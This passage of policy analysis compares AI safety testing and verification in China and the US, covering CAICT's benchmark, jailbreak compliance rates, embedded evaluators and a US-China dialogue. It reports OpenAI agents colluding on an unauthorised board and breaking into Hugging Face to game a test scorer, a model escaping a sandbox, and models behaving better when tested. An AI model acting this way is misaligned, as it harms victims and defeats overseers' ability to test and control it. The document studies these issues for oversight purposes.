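CAICT's main tool is the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests it launched with more than 30 organisations through the AIIA. CAICT reports that the benchmark contains over a million test items and more than 20 methods of attack, including prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into material the model reads. The original version covers content security, data security and ethics, while a 2025 revision has five areas, one of them labelled "frontier". In its January 2026 report, CAICT still describes the benchmark as a content security project. For tests of dangerous capabilities, it cites the Frontier Model Forum and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI.

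CAICT has tested at least one frontier risk seriously. In November 2025 it released an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". When testers without expert knowledge asked for attack code, they got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced attacks. CAICT published these unflattering findings even though all three developers had signed the pledge.

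But those ratings are totals, so a customer can't use them to tell which company's models to avoid. CAICT also published a first round of benchmark results in April 2024, but it does not appear to publish a regular table of every signatory's scores. Because the coding models were open source, CAICT could test them without seeing how their developers worked.

When CAICT presented CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), it said that testing and verification would follow. There is still no public sign that CAICT has confirmed any of the 18 companies' disclosures from July 2025. A model's test score could not confirm a company's claim to have an independent red team, because someone has to find out whether the team exists and whether anyone listens to it.

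### What the state may know and not publish

Chinese officials may know much more than they publish. The CAC receives the tests companies submit with their filings, CAICT may hold private results, and security agencies have their own experts. Secret tests for frontier risks might push companies to keep their promises, but they would do little to reassure outsiders.

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese officials have tested whether a new model can help with pathogens. If the officials would stay silent either way, their silence gives the foreign government no reason to change its estimate. An announcement that the model had passed would be some evidence that they had tested it. It would be better evidence if the same officials sometimes announced failures, because that would show they don't only report passes.

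American testing has a similar problem. Some of it is secret, and Beijing has no more reason to trust those tests than Washington has to trust Chinese ones. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and agencies measure its hacking ability against a classified benchmark. Also that month, officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, to pause publication of its evaluations.

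There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a weapon could help someone build one. The two governments could still let a small group of foreign experts read these results in confidence, but neither appears to have offered that.

### What open weights let outsiders test

Outsiders can check more once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, repeat the developer's tests and add new ones. They can also train away its refusals to find out what it would do for a determined criminal, which customers of a closed American model usually cannot do. For example, Z.ai published its scores for GLM-5.3 on several hacking tests, and a foreign laboratory with access to the same tests could check the scores without Z.ai's help.

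CAISI did this kind of work on DeepSeek in an evaluation published in September 2025. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their tasks. These numbers are dated, because DeepSeek has released newer models since. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win customers. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so a Chinese university that suspected bias could run its own version of the tests.

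Concordia AI, which has offices in Beijing and Singapore, runs a more regular check called the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. It tests Chinese and foreign models for dangerous capabilities and the strength of their safeguards, and combines the results into a risk index. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026 while safety on loss of control stagnated. In August, after launching version 2.0, the group announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the platform, so the danger may not have grown as much as the indices did.

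Concordia AI is the closest thing China has to an independent public tester of frontier risks. It isn't a complete outsider, since it has worked with CAICT to collect examples of good practice, but it did not write the pledge and has published results that are unflattering to the industry. Foreign testers can also find problems. The Standard reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute.

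Outside tests don't show what a developer did before release. A model that refuses every dangerous request may come from a company that tested it for months or from one that did little testing and got lucky. If the model fails, outsiders can't tell whether the company missed the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. CAICT also cites research in which strong reasoning models behaved more safely when they were being tested than in ordinary use, which would make the results of even careful outside tests too optimistic.

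### The Hugging Face investigations

The outside investigations of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face best illustrate what inside access adds. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 incident report. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research then examined the incident.

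METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but finding out how the agents had organised themselves required OpenAI's records.

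METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the cybersecurity test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The usual explanation, given in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, is that they were trying to cheat on the test. If METR is right, a company that merely hid the answers better might see the same behaviour again.

METR's investigation depended on OpenAI keeping the records and letting METR read them, and on the victim, Hugging Face, noticing the attack and going public. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker defences, or one that preferred to keep quiet, METR might have had nothing to investigate. The Standard reports that Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

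Ordinary testing before release would not have helped. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually seen only a model's final version, shortly before its public release, while the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also reveals little about the company's monitoring or how it responds to warnings.

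### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had begun giving a METR team this access by 15 October, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

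Accenture is an odd choice for an independent evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for its work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that an independent evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. A critical report could damage a valuable partnership, though Accenture may still do honest work.

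OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce and Goodfire, which build tools for understanding how models behave and how they work internally.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
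| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Apollo has much more access than outside testers usually get. It can question unfinished versions of a model and see training data, the results of training runs and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions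 and limits of its work is an essential part of the agreement.

The rules are tighter for conversations with staff. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a failed safety test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let Apollo publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers might suspect a problem without learning what it was. These rules matter most for finding out whether OpenAI acted on its results, because an ignored warning may leave few traces in test data.

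Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees at all. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that evaluators can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of evaluators but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He seems right on both counts, since evaluators need permission to talk to some staff and few employees do.

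None of the four organisations in the programme appears to be responsible for checking OpenAI's tests for biological weapons risk. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use.

No embedded evaluator appears to have published findings by early December. Apollo Research announced its four-month pilot without a start date, so its reports may not appear until well into 2027. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies largely ignore the findings. American companies could also end most of these arrangements when they become inconvenient, though not the audits that Illinois will require.

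Asia Society says CnAISDA seems to have good relations with leading Chinese laboratories, but finds no sign that evaluators work as closely with them as CAISI does with American companies. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are voluntary, and CAISI can't stop those companies from releasing a model.

### Employees, courts and reporters

Even good evaluators will miss things that employees know. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make it harder for outsiders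 to learn what employees know.

California's SB 53 protects staff who work on severe risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR, so an OpenAI employee who wants legal protection is safer reporting to the government than to an evaluator.

American courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case could take years or end in a settlement that keeps the evidence private. But OpenAI can't choose what the state asks for the way it can with Apollo.

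Lawsuits are a much weaker check on these promises in China than in the West. Plaintiffs have far less power to obtain a company's internal documents, and courts follow central policy. Chinese courts do decide private disputes about AI. In 2024, for example, the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose voice a company had copied. But if a company skips a test for frontier risks, there may be no victim to bring a case.

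Chinese reporters have exposed dangerous products. In 2008 a Shanghai newspaper named Sanlu as the dairy company whose milk powder was making babies ill, and the scandal led to prosecutions and a new food safety law. The state has since tightened its control of the press. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 after he warned colleagues about a new virus, although officials later withdrew the reprimand. His case could discourage an engineer from warning the public about an AI model.

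Telling foreigners could be even riskier. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have banned sharing undisclosed security flaws in network products with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It isn't clear how far this covers weaknesses in an AI model, but a cautious researcher would hesitate to send one to the UK AI Security Institute. In December 2021, MIIT suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after the company reported a serious flaw in widely used software to the foreign group that maintained it, but did not promptly tell the ministry.

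Chinese employees can still complain to regulators, and officials might act on what they hear. This helps the state check companies, but it doesn't help outsiders check the companies or the state. Foreign journalists and analysts do some checking by testing public models and counting what companies publish, but they can't easily find out what happened inside a company when nobody there can safely talk to them.

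### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

The two governments could check each other's claims, and they have at least begun to talk. An AI dialogue was one result of the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, although only Beijing formally announced it at the time, according to Asia Society. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that both governments confirmed the plan in September. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. They set the next exchange for November and don't mention verification.

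Before that month's summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that both countries planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

Few results are known. After the leaders met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (both accounts are in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The military agreement does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government seems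 to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place or whether anyone exchanged testing methods.

Sharing methods would be useful, but an American official could learn how a Chinese laboratory tests for pathogen knowledge and still not know whether DeepSeek ran the test. The incident channel would work only if governments knew about an incident and were willing to admit it. In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's disclosure to identify its own agents, and a government that relies on companies for information would probably learn even later.

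Asia Society also sees a practical obstacle in both countries, where few people have both the skill to test models and the authority to make decisions. CAISI has no obvious Chinese counterpart, because CnAISDA does no testing of its own. Chinese researchers say they need access to American models to judge their safety, but officials in Washington can easily see that request as an attempt to acquire the technology.

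Open weights could help with part of this problem. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could run the same tests on the same published Chinese model and compare results without either country revealing a secret. If the results matched, each side would have some reason to trust the other's methods. But someone would still need to see the company's records to check whether it had tested the model before releasing it, and neither government has publicly proposed to allow that.
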